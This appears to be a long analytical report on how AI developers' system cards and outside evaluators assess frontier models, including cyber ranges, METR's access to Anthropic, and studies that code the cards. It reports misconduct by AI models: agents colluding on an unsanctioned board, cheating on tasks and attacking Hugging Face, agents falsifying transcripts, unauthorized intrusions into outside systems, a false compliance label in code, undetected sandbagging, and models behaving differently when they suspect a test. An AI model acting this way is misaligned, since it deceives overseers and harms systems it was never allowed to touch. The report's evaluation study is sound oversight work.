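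The survey of 18 staff was aimed at a narrower question, and one person thought the model could already replace a junior researcher or engineer. Even if Anthropic had picked the 18 at random, the share of all its technical staff who agreed could have been anywhere from almost nothing to 27%. The survey also asked about strengths and limitations, which gave staff some chance to report unexpected capabilities. But people judge a model on their own work, so AI researchers would probably not notice a new skill in a field such as chemistry.

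In one anecdote from the "Impressions" section, a tester was surprised to find that the model had got a set of programming tools running on an unsupported system by downloading a program built for a different system and altering it. It's hard to imagine a benchmark that would test for this. Anthropic warns that such observations are illustrative and shouldn't count for or against the formal tests.

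Published impressions of a model can also contain basic errors. The day after the card came out, Anthropic removed a quote from its "Impressions" section because Claude Opus 4.6 had written it. The September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has no such section.

### Agents that found one another

On July 8, 2026, OpenAI began an experiment with tens of thousands of agents on the exploit test ExploitGym, each supposed to work in isolation. By July 13, about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

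Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026). They found that many of the agents had accidentally impossible tasks and began looking for ways to cheat. Their attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the automated scorer worked. Together, the agents reached milestones that they could not have reached alone, often because some ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk. Tests that score agents one at a time can't detect this kind of capability.

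The 1,200 agents were at most about 6% of those launched. Once a few agents had set up the board, others could join, so this was closer to one case with 1,200 participants than to 1,200 separate cases. We can infer little from the percentage about how often a similar experiment would go the same way.

METR's evidence also had gaps. The data left out a small part of the activity, and the transcripts were so long that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, the agents had falsified parts of the record. The falsifications were small, but they are a problem for any method of discovery that depends on reading transcripts.

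By September 3, OpenAI had turned the incident into measurements. The GPT-6 Astra card has a section called "Unintended Agent-to-agent Communication", with two main results:

| Measurement | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speculated about other agents and possible contact during hard ExploitGym tasks | 43% | Under 4% |
| Engaged with a simulated message board | 84% | 27% |
| Followed improper instructions on the board | 52% | 0% |

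Astra's improvement on the message board test is large, especially since OpenAI repeatedly revised the test to provoke the behavior. The first row is harder to interpret because it depends on what the models write in their chain of thought. According to the same card, Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there, and this could explain part of the drop.

All three rows measure propensity, not how much a group of agents could achieve together, which was arguably the most important discovery in July. OpenAI also noticed in internal testing that agents working for the same user communicate with each other, and acknowledges that its measurements don't cover this.

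### From "very low" to "low"

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three cases. According to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a misconfigured test environment had let the models reach the internet, and the models were deliberately run without cyber safeguards. On August 4, the AI Security Institute reported a separate case in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet during the institute's own testing. In that case, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

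Anthropic found the first three cases by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts that staff came across in August while gathering material for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth case, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 had got into an outside system in January 2026, about seven months earlier.

Anthropic's April risk update, published with the Mythos Preview card, rated the risk from misaligned models as very low, though higher than for earlier models. Anthropic did not yet know about the January incident. The August risk report raised the rating to "low" and, as Axios reported, cited the recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic kept the new rating for Mythos 5.1 in the September card, explaining that the change reflected greater uncertainty after the disclosures.

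A change based on uncertainty is reasonable, since the incidents showed the company's earlier checks had missed things. But readers can't tell from two adjectives how much the estimated risk rose. The same report contained another late discovery. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic retroactively revised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons after disclosing that a gap in one of its classifiers had gone unnoticed for eleven months.

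### How developers correct their cards

Both companies keep dated changelogs at the front of their cards. The entries range from typing errors to changes in a headline conclusion.

| Card | Developer | Date | Correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | September 2, 2025 | Replaced wrong results on impossible coding tasks |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | April 8, 2026 | Removed the misattributed quote and updated the findings of an outside welfare group |
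| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Anthropic | June 25, 2026 | Changed alignment risk in the summary from "low" to "very low", to match the body |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | September 9, 2026 | Removed a comparison plot and expanded the limitations of the alignment tests |

The correct Opus 4 results had been public since August 5, 2025, in an addendum for its successor, Opus 4.1. For four weeks, Anthropic had both the correct and incorrect figures in circulation, and anyone who read only the original card got the incorrect ones. The June correction could mislead readers who had saved the first version of the Mythos 5 summary. If they compared it with the September card, they would have seen "low" both times and missed the change of rating.

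In its September 9 update, OpenAI added that finding no failures in its tests doesn't show that the model is reliable in other settings. The caveat is useful, but it came six days after the release, when many people had presumably already read the card. OpenAI said it removed the plot to reduce confusion, but as a result later readers can't compare the plot with the new text.

These changelogs mostly correct mistakes in the card. New information about the model tends to appear elsewhere. Anthropic described the summer's incidents in separate posts and changed its rating in a risk report, while the updates that the EU's Code requires go to regulators. To learn a developer's current view of an older model, readers also need the later documents.

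### When a model recognizes a test

Models increasingly notice that they may be in a test, which affects how much developers can learn from their behavior there. Anthropic looked for signs of this awareness in Mythos Preview's internal activity as well as in its text. In the main set of behavioral tests, the model showed awareness of a possible test in 7.6% of its turns, and in most of these it didn't say so. In a sample of about 2,700 turns from employees' coding sessions, the figure was about 0.3%. The rate was more than 20 times as high in the tests, but the test scenarios also had much higher stakes than ordinary coding.

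Anthropic then tested whether this awareness changed the model's behavior. Researchers took an early version of the model and suppressed the internal patterns linked to recognizing tests. Misaligned behavior rose moderately, mostly because the model became more willing to help with misuse, but it stayed below the levels of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Suppressing random patterns had smaller effects. The ordinary tests therefore probably understated the model's misaligned behavior somewhat, but not enough to change how it ranked against those older models.

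GPT-6 Astra showed signs of suspecting an evaluation more often than its predecessor, Sol. When OpenAI had both models continue the same 54,218 internal coding tasks in a simulation, such signs appeared in the reasoning of 9.6% of Astra's runs and 2.8% of Sol's. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehavior than Sol, and about 57% fewer when OpenAI excluded the tasks on which either model had shown these signs. This is decent evidence that the improvement isn't just good behavior under observation, but OpenAI couldn't exclude tasks on which a model suspected a test without writing it down.

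In other tests, the nonprofit Apollo Research found that Astra voiced awareness of being tested in about half of its runs at maximum reasoning effort. Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehavior substantial evidence about the model's alignment, partly because of this awareness and partly because Apollo had only a few days for testing. OpenAI compares tests in which a model reasons about how it will be graded to contaminated tests, since the score may be misleading in both cases.

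A model that recognizes a capability test could also deliberately do badly on it. When testers told Astra to underperform, it was able to do so without the monitors noticing. Anthropic's monitoring found no sign that Mythos Preview had deliberately underperformed during internal use.

Observing a model's ordinary work reduces the problem of models suspecting a test, because they seldom do so there, but it doesn't remove it. In two training episodes, Mythos Preview's internal activity suggested that it was thinking about a grader, though its written reasoning didn't mention one. In one of these episodes, it broke a rule and left a false label in its code saying that it had complied. A reviewer could have found the label by reading the code, but not the apparent reason for it. Monitoring a model's reasoning can also change that reasoning. In one evaluation, just telling Astra that a monitor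 was present could make it write much less.

A model can also make the opposite mistake and believe that real work is a test. The AI Security Institute saw Astra attack outside targets in a simulation, often while considering that the setting might be simulated. If Astra attacks only when it has correctly recognized a simulation, the result is weak evidence of how it would act in the real world. But the institute points out that in earlier security incidents, models from other companies wrongly stated that parts of their environment were simulated, and then exceeded the limits of their task.

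## Tests by outside evaluators

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked AI models' cyber skills since 2023. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, AISI could compare it with older models on tests that Anthropic had not designed.

The simpler tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". AISI sorts them into four levels, from technical non-expert to expert. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI called this "continued improvement" and described only the results on its simulated networks as a significant improvement.

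A capture-the-flag challenge tests one skill, whereas a real attack chains dozens of steps across several machines. AISI therefore builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. One of them, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps, from scouting a company's network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. Each model in the table could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

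| Model | Completed "The Last Ones" | Average steps (of 32) | Completed "Cooling Tower" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 | None |
| Mythos Preview, first snapshot | 3 of 10 | 22 | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – | None |
| Mythos Preview, newer snapshot | 6 of 10 | – | 3 of 10 |

AISI published the average number of steps completed as well as the number of full completions. On average, Opus 4.6 already got halfway through the task, while the first snapshot of Mythos Preview got about two-thirds of the way and sometimes finished. Finishing therefore looks more like the result of steady progress on a long task than a new kind of ability.

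The ranges are easier to attack than most real targets. They have no active defenders or defensive software. The model starts with access to the network and isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone had given it access. The tests can't show whether it could stay hidden from a security team.

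The results may also understate the model's abilities, since its scores were still rising at 100 million tokens. Its initial failure on "Cooling Tower", a range built around industrial control systems, is little evidence of its skill with such systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary office network before reaching them.

### A trend estimated before the model appeared

Calling a capability a surprise requires an earlier forecast, and AISI had something close to one. In February 2026, it estimated internally how fast models' cyber time horizons were growing. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, in this case 80%, where length is the time human experts take. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

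According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The previous November, the institute had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Over a year, the faster rate multiplies the horizon by about six and the slower one by less than three. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above even the faster trend.

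AISI did not intend the trend as a prediction and published the figure only afterwards, but the February estimate could not have been adjusted to make Mythos Preview look unusual. The doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any single earlier model is left out, so the trend doesn't depend on one odd result.

It is much harder to say how far above the trend the two models were. Only six of AISI's tasks take experts eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep the results comparable with older results. The tests include no harder tasks that it could fail, so the upper error bar on its estimated horizon is very large.

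### The snapshot that misled comparisons

AISI first tested the model before Anthropic released it to partners, and later received a newer snapshot. The April result was 3 completions out of 10, the same as GPT-5.5's. The newer snapshot achieved 6 out of 10 and was the first model to complete "Cooling Tower".

Epoch AI traced part of the public argument over Mythos Preview to this mix-up. Some published benchmark results came from the early snapshot, which was close to GPT-5.5 in cyber skills. Anthropic's partners had received the stronger version on April 7. People who said Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5 were therefore often right only about the early snapshot, which was not the version in use.

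By themselves, the completions on "The Last Ones" are weak evidence of a difference between the snapshots. Two models that each succeed 45% of the time would differ by three or more completions in about a quarter of such comparisons. The "Cooling Tower" completions and the results on other benchmarks make it more likely that the difference is real.

AISI concluded that a notable jump in capability can happen without a new model release. Developers who quote an outside test in a system card should therefore name the snapshot the evaluators tested and say whether they trained the model further afterwards.

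### Seven months ahead of trend

Epoch AI also combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a cyber version of its capabilities index. In June, it estimated that the released version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap slightly, but both are above zero, so both models were very probably ahead of the trend.

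Epoch AI treated 65% as a perfect score on ExploitGym because the test's developers told it that only 60% to 70% of the software flaws in the test allow full control of the program. It found that any ceiling of 50% or more gave similar results. It left out Anthropic's latest exploit results, partly because the highest achievable score is unknown.

The index is not fully independent of Anthropic. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from ExploitBench, ExploitGym, SCONE-bench and AISI's ranges. Anthropic built SCONE-bench and ran its own models on ExploitBench and ExploitGym. It neither built nor ran AISI's ranges, which makes them an especially valuable check, even though they involve only two networks.

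### Building exploits and finding flaws

Most of these benchmarks measure whether a model can exploit a flaw that someone has already described. Anthropic had also claimed a leap in finding flaws, but Epoch AI found no public benchmark of that skill hard enough to distinguish between the best models. Epoch AI instead looked at what happened when companies began using Mythos Preview.

At 21 notable organizations, the number of newly recorded flaws of high or critical severity was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But these organizations were using the model through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for securing important software, which offered up to $100 million in credits. OpenAI was paying for similar work. With that much extra searching, an older model might have produced a large part of the rise.

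The partners' reports don't settle the question either. Mozilla judged the model to be as good as elite security researchers, though it found no new classes of flaw. Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks, but the company was also using OpenAI's models, so the result isn't specific to Mythos Preview. All the partners had received free credits from Anthropic, and Epoch AI cautions against treating them as neutral.

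By contrast, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw in curl, a widely used library for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than earlier tools had.

Epoch AI takes the curl result as a sign that AI was already very good at finding flaws. That is plausible, because curl's maintainers had reportedly used several AI scanners before. But a saturated test would give the same result. If careful people and earlier tools have removed nearly every flaw, even a much better model has little left to find. The result shows that Mythos Preview found little new in one exceptionally well-checked program, and generalizing from that to ordinary software would be risky.

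Epoch AI also cites a claim by the startup AISLE that certain small open models can spot some of the flaws Anthropic had publicized. AISLE works on AI-based software security, so it gains commercially if customers believe they don't need a restricted frontier model. Even if its claim is true, much of Anthropic's could still hold, because recognizing a flaw in a given piece of code is easier than finding it among millions of lines, most of which are sound. A model that flagged all code as suspicious would also catch every flaw, so the result means little without the rate of false alarms.

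Larger open models follow the frontier fairly closely. AISI found that the best one it had tested, GLM-5.2 from June 2026, matched Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks and the older Opus 4.5 on cyber ranges. These results put it four to seven months behind the frontier.

Anthropic's own narrowed OSS-Fuzz set is the closest thing to a test of finding flaws on a fixed budget. Mythos Preview caused a crash in 76.7% of trials and the later Claude Opus 4.8 in 61.5%, a far smaller gap than on exploits. This fits Epoch AI's conclusion that the advance was clear for building exploits but unclear for finding flaws. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws mainly because it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious. That would still matter, because people have to check each report.

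AISI and Epoch AI measured what the model could do and how far it was from a trend. Their results support Anthropic's claim of a jump in capability, but none of this outside work tested whether Anthropic had trained the model for exploits. The results would look the same if the company had trained it on thousands of exploit exercises.

### METR's look inside Anthropic

Outside evaluators can test a model's cyber skills if they have access to the model, but METR needed Anthropic's records to judge whether AI was speeding up the company's research. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic provided training metrics, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviews with researchers.

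Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's work took about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) left out the qualification about well-specified tasks and reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

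METR found that scores on the AECI, Anthropic's capability index, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks produced estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

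The unreleased models changed public understanding the most. Anthropic had concluded in its September card that Mythos Preview's jump was a one-time event, and Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could support this conclusion. When METR included the internal models, it found a lasting change of pace more plausible. Outsiders who relied on the system cards could not see this.

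METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, but Anthropic staff had no consensus, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A gain in individual productivity also speeds up overall progress by much less.

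### What the August risk report left out

METR also found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two.

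METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. Anthropic's wording, "less than two", was accurate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The difference mattered because Anthropic's example of a dramatic acceleration was a doubling of the pace. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought after reading the assessment that Anthropic had already crossed that threshold.

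Outside reviewers can also agree with a developer's conclusion but find the developer's evidence insufficient. When METR reviewed the February risk report, it agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone. It based its agreement on its own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

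Readers can't check the November assessment in the same way, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal.

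Anthropic's reason for the redactions is credible, but it means the public is likely to see less of an evaluator's evidence on this question when that evidence is better.

### Three levels of access

An evaluator's access largely decides which claims it can check. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide access into three parts: what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how much time they get. They combine the first two into three levels:

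| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might suit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AL1 | Black-box: send prompts and read the answers | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Grey-box: also fine-tune the model and see some of its internal activity | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: full access to its internal workings | Comprehensive | A step change, or a release that depends on the results |

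Giving evaluators more access to a model mainly reduces the risk that they miss a capability. Black-box testers depend on finding the right prompts and, like ARC with GPT-4, can't use fine-tuning to bring out a hidden ability. The main drawback of more access is the security risk. Charnock and colleagues note that someone who sees the probabilities behind a model's answers may be able to work out details of its design, so they suggest that evaluators work on site or through controlled interfaces.

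To test a claim that a capability emerged without training, outside evaluators need information about the model's training more than access to the model. Under minimal disclosure, a developer names the fields that its fine-tuning covered. Under substantial disclosure, it also gives the share of the data that could serve dangerous purposes, which might show whether the share of security material had grown since the previous model. Only comprehensive disclosure lets evaluators search the training data themselves. Outsiders would need close to that level of disclosure to test Anthropic's statement about Mythos Preview's exploits.

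The levels don't fit every evaluation. METR saw far more internal information than most outsiders do, but it neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. It could analyze the models' scores, but it couldn't find a skill that Anthropic's tests had missed.

Time is often the tightest limit on outside evaluators. The EU's Code of Practice describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. A week is enough to run existing tests and find obvious problems, but usually not to design new tests or rerun failed ones. With a longer period before release, however, the developer may keep changing the model, leaving evaluators with results for an outdated snapshot.

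### Evaluators inside the companies

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, but its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

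OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, announcing agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

Terms of publication vary, and some differ from those of METR's earlier work. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes a lighter review based solely on Anthropic's internal report.

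| Arrangement | Access | Developer's control over publication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR's misalignment review, October 20 | Internal risk report only | Veto and redaction; Anthropic used neither |
| METR's acceleration assessment, November 5 | Internal data and interviews | Redaction; Anthropic removed most of the key evidence |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Similar to an employee's | No veto, but narrow redactions |
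| OpenAI's four embedded assessors | An agreed scope for each | Redaction of confidential information and requests for delay |

Anthropic could have blocked the October review but made no substantive changes to it, while it heavily redacted the November assessment. The amount of sensitive material the evaluators had seen evidently mattered more than the formal right to veto. The right to disclose redactions therefore matters a lot, because without it readers would have assumed the November evidence was complete.

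In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties could not audit the company, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

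The November assessment is some evidence against the charge about independence, because METR publicly criticized Anthropic's wording on a sensitive subject. The objection about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic could decline individual requests for information during the assessment, and it decided what METR had to leave out. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to bank examiners, but bank examiners have legal powers that METR lacks.

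Evaluators also need expertise and repeatable tests, said Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, according to EconoTimes. AISI can run the next model through "The Last Ones" and compare the results with those for Mythos Preview. Another group can't repeat METR's assessment unless Anthropic gives it the same data, so for now no one else has checked METR's judgment about the pace of research.

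## Studies that compare the cards themselves

Someone who reads a single card can see what the developer reported but will have trouble noticing what it left out. Several groups have therefore checked many cards, or the policies behind them, against a fixed list of questions. In this method, which researchers call coding, a coder records whether each document answers each question. None of these groups set out to study emergent capabilities, but their results show how often cards contain the details needed to judge claims about such capabilities.

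### How three cards described their biology tests

STREAM is a standard for reporting benchmarks that measure whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. Its developers consulted experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The first version has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat the test addresses, the test's construction and grading, elicitation, the model's performance, a baseline such as human experts' scores, and the interpretation of the results. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so at most 23 apply to one test.

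In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to the spring 2025 cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the researchers independently gave each criterion full, partial or no credit, but only one initially scored the Gemini card. All three then met to settle disagreements, in a few cases by majority vote. They also asked the companies' safety teams for objections before finalizing the results.

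Scores varied a lot, even between tests in the same card. The o3 card at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test but only 8 of 22 for another. The Claude 4 card's best result was 11 of 23, and the Gemini card's was 5 of 19. Together, though, the cards at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, so each company could have improved its reporting a good deal by copying the others.

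No card met the other seven criteria, which included an example question from the test, a full account of elicitation, and a statement of which results would have changed the developer's conclusion.

The format of a test can hide a gain, as in one case that Reed and colleagues examined. The o3 card includes a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, on which o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks a single right answer. SecureBio, which developed the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model has to find every right answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The easier version may have been saturated.

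The Gemini card compared the new model with older Gemini models and showed a modest improvement on the previous one, but it left out the more surprising comparison with people. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, though the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test.

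The study covers only three cards, which the researchers chose partly because they were unusually detailed. It also leaves out red-teaming, in which experts probe a model for weaknesses, and trials with human participants. Those methods are probably more likely than fixed-question benchmarks to reveal an unexpected skill. The cards are now more than a year old, and Reed and colleagues already had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed.

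### Comparisons across companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, compares companies' tests for dangerous capabilities. Its July 2025 comparison covered seven companies and rated the level of detail in four areas: biology and chemistry, cyber offense, AI research, and scheming or misalignment. By its count, Anthropic's Claude 4 card had 122 pages, OpenAI's o3 card about 32, and Meta's Llama 4 card about 15. The institute found no card for xAI's Grok 3, and DeepSeek's technical report on R1 had nothing on safety tests. The November 2025 version added an eighth company and kept the same four areas, but it described the tests instead of rating their detail.

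The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine companies and 37 indicators. Seven outside experts graded the companies on evidence collected up to June 3. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+ and xAI a D−, while Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers could weigh the indicators within each domain as they liked, so two of them could give different grades even if they agreed on the facts. The overall grade reflects the quality of a card even less closely, because it also depends on factors such as whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence.

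A study that codes one card per company can miss the most informative one. For Anthropic, the index examined the card for Claude Opus 4.7, although the index's introduction calls the vulnerability skills of "Anthropic's Mythos system" unprecedented. The index reports that no company had run a human uplift trial, which measures how much a model improves people's performance on a dangerous task, for the selected flagship models. But Anthropic had run such a trial for Mythos Preview, with a virology protocol, and reported it in April. The finding is accurate for the selected models, but a reader could easily conclude that Anthropic had stopped running these trials.

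Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) collected a broader set of 22 model and system cards, about 476,000 words in total, for *Model cards...collect 'em all?* in the newsletter Free Systems. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, and Anthropic's were the longest. Some cards reported dozens of quantitative tests and others only a handful. Companies often tested different things, and when they used the same benchmark, they might use different versions, subsets of tasks, scaffolds or amounts of reasoning. As a result, two models could each have a long table of scores but few scores that a reader could compare.

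Campsie and colleagues wanted to condense all this into trading cards. Unlike Reed and colleagues' study, their essay doesn't set out a coding method. The GPT-6 Astra card in Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a collection that has since grown to 28 models, shows how hard the task is. It gives the model's ARC-AGI-3 score as 99.9, which is the score with OpenAI's own scaffold. The model did far worse with ARC Prize's standard scaffold.

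Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index is broader still. The Future of Life Institute cites the index's October 2023 and May 2024 editions as a baseline for developers' general openness about their models. This baseline helps track openness over time, but judging a claim about one capability requires much more specific questions.

### Whether any study asks about unexpected capabilities

The nonprofit SaferAI came closest, though it studied companies' safety policies instead of their cards. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the policies of 12 companies from 0% to 100% on each of 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher initially scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more reviewed every score.

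Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best policy on every criterion would have scored 54%.

One criterion is whether a company commits to a process for identifying unknown risks, for example through open-ended red-teaming. All 12 companies scored 10% or less. Amazon and G42 indicated that red-teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA wrote that it might test for "emerging risks", but no company described a search for new kinds of danger. On most other criteria, a low-scoring company could copy a higher-scoring one, but on this one no company offered much to copy.

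Companies did slightly better at looking for new risks after release. Meta and Cohere scored 50% for this, while nine of the 12 scored 10% or less. Meta also scored 75% for having a way to add newly discovered risks to its risk models. But its process starts only when a model can carry out a whole threat scenario, so it could miss a skill that supplies one crucial step.

A company with a low score on unknown risks may still search for them, but it hasn't promised to. For example, Anthropic published research on open-ended red-teaming in 2022 but got no credit for it because its policy didn't mention the practice. xAI, by contrast, promised in its policy to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a card. The scores are also dated, since Anthropic has rewritten the policy that Stelling and colleagues assessed. SaferAI also helped G42 write its policy, which came third overall.

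SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, included system cards. Stelling and colleagues left them out this time, partly because the cards varied so much in depth, even between models from the same company, that scoring them consistently was difficult. They also worried that including the cards would favor companies that publish more.

The 2026 *AI Safety Index* uses SaferAI's indicators for safety policies and includes a row on identifying unknown risks. For OpenAI, the row lists adversarial testing, red-teaming and bug bounties, which the Future of Life Institute describes as ways to find unknown vulnerabilities in OpenAI's corporate, research and product systems. This is different from looking for unknown capabilities in a model. Google promises to keep assessing whether other areas might carry severe risks, and Meta holds threat-modeling exercises for models with new capabilities. Anthropic specifies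 no measures for finding new risk areas before release.

| Study | Nearest item to an unexpected capability | What the item would miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reed and colleagues | Whether the card predicts near-term performance | Skills that no test covers |
| Stelling and colleagues | Whether the policy commits to a search for unknown risks | Whether anyone searched, and what they found |
| Future of Life Institute (2026) | The row on identifying unknown risks | The same, since the row describes policies |
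| Free Systems | What changes between generations of models | Whether the developer expected the change |

The item on predictions is useful because readers need an earlier forecast to recognize a surprise. In the card for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, OpenAI wrote that the model had no plausible chance of reaching the High threshold for AI self-improvement. About seven months later, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 High. If the April card had included a forecast for the next few models, readers could have told whether OpenAI expected this.

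One of the index's reviewers criticized companies for an "overly narrow definition of dangerous capabilities" and for not discussing how they choose risks. The comparisons are narrow in a similar way. The index's table of dangerous capability tests covers a fixed set of areas, which grew from four to five when the 2026 edition added manipulation. If a company's card reported an alarming new skill in another area, the table would have no row for it.

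### A coding scheme for emergent capabilities

A study of emergent capabilities would need its own questions. The nine items below cover what a reader needs to know about a claim that a capability is emergent. The scheme and the codes are the author's illustration, not a research result. Each set of codes covers one capability in one card, because a card of more than 200 pages can report one skill carefully and another in a single sentence. A dash means the item is uncoded, not that the card omits it.

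| Item | What the coder records | Mythos Preview: browser exploits | GPT-6.2: biology research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sense of emergence | Appeared with scale, side effect of training, or surprise | Side effect, according to the technical post | No claim; one test looks for surprises |
| Origin | Whether the developer says it trained for the skill | Not "explicitly", according to the technical post | – |
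| Metric | What counts as success | Reading a secret and copying it to another folder | Accuracy and novelty, scored separately (EUREKA-Bench) |
| Baseline model | Older models that took the same test | Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | – |
| Attempts | Number of tasks, and of tries at each | 50 groups of crashes, five tries from each | 21 experiments to predict (Bio-Probe) |
| Elicitation | Tools, help and obstacles | Crashes supplied; browser sandbox and other defenses absent | – |
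| How discovered | Planned test, monitoring or chance | Researchers' experiment, later a formal test | Planned tests in a field that OpenAI chose |
| Outside check | Who else tested the skill, and what they checked | Outside groups tested cyber skills, but not the origin | Academics supplied unpublished results for Bio-Probe, which is not a check on the scores |
| Later correction | Changes to the claim or its comparisons | Opus 4.6's score on a related test, CyberGym, revised a week later | – |

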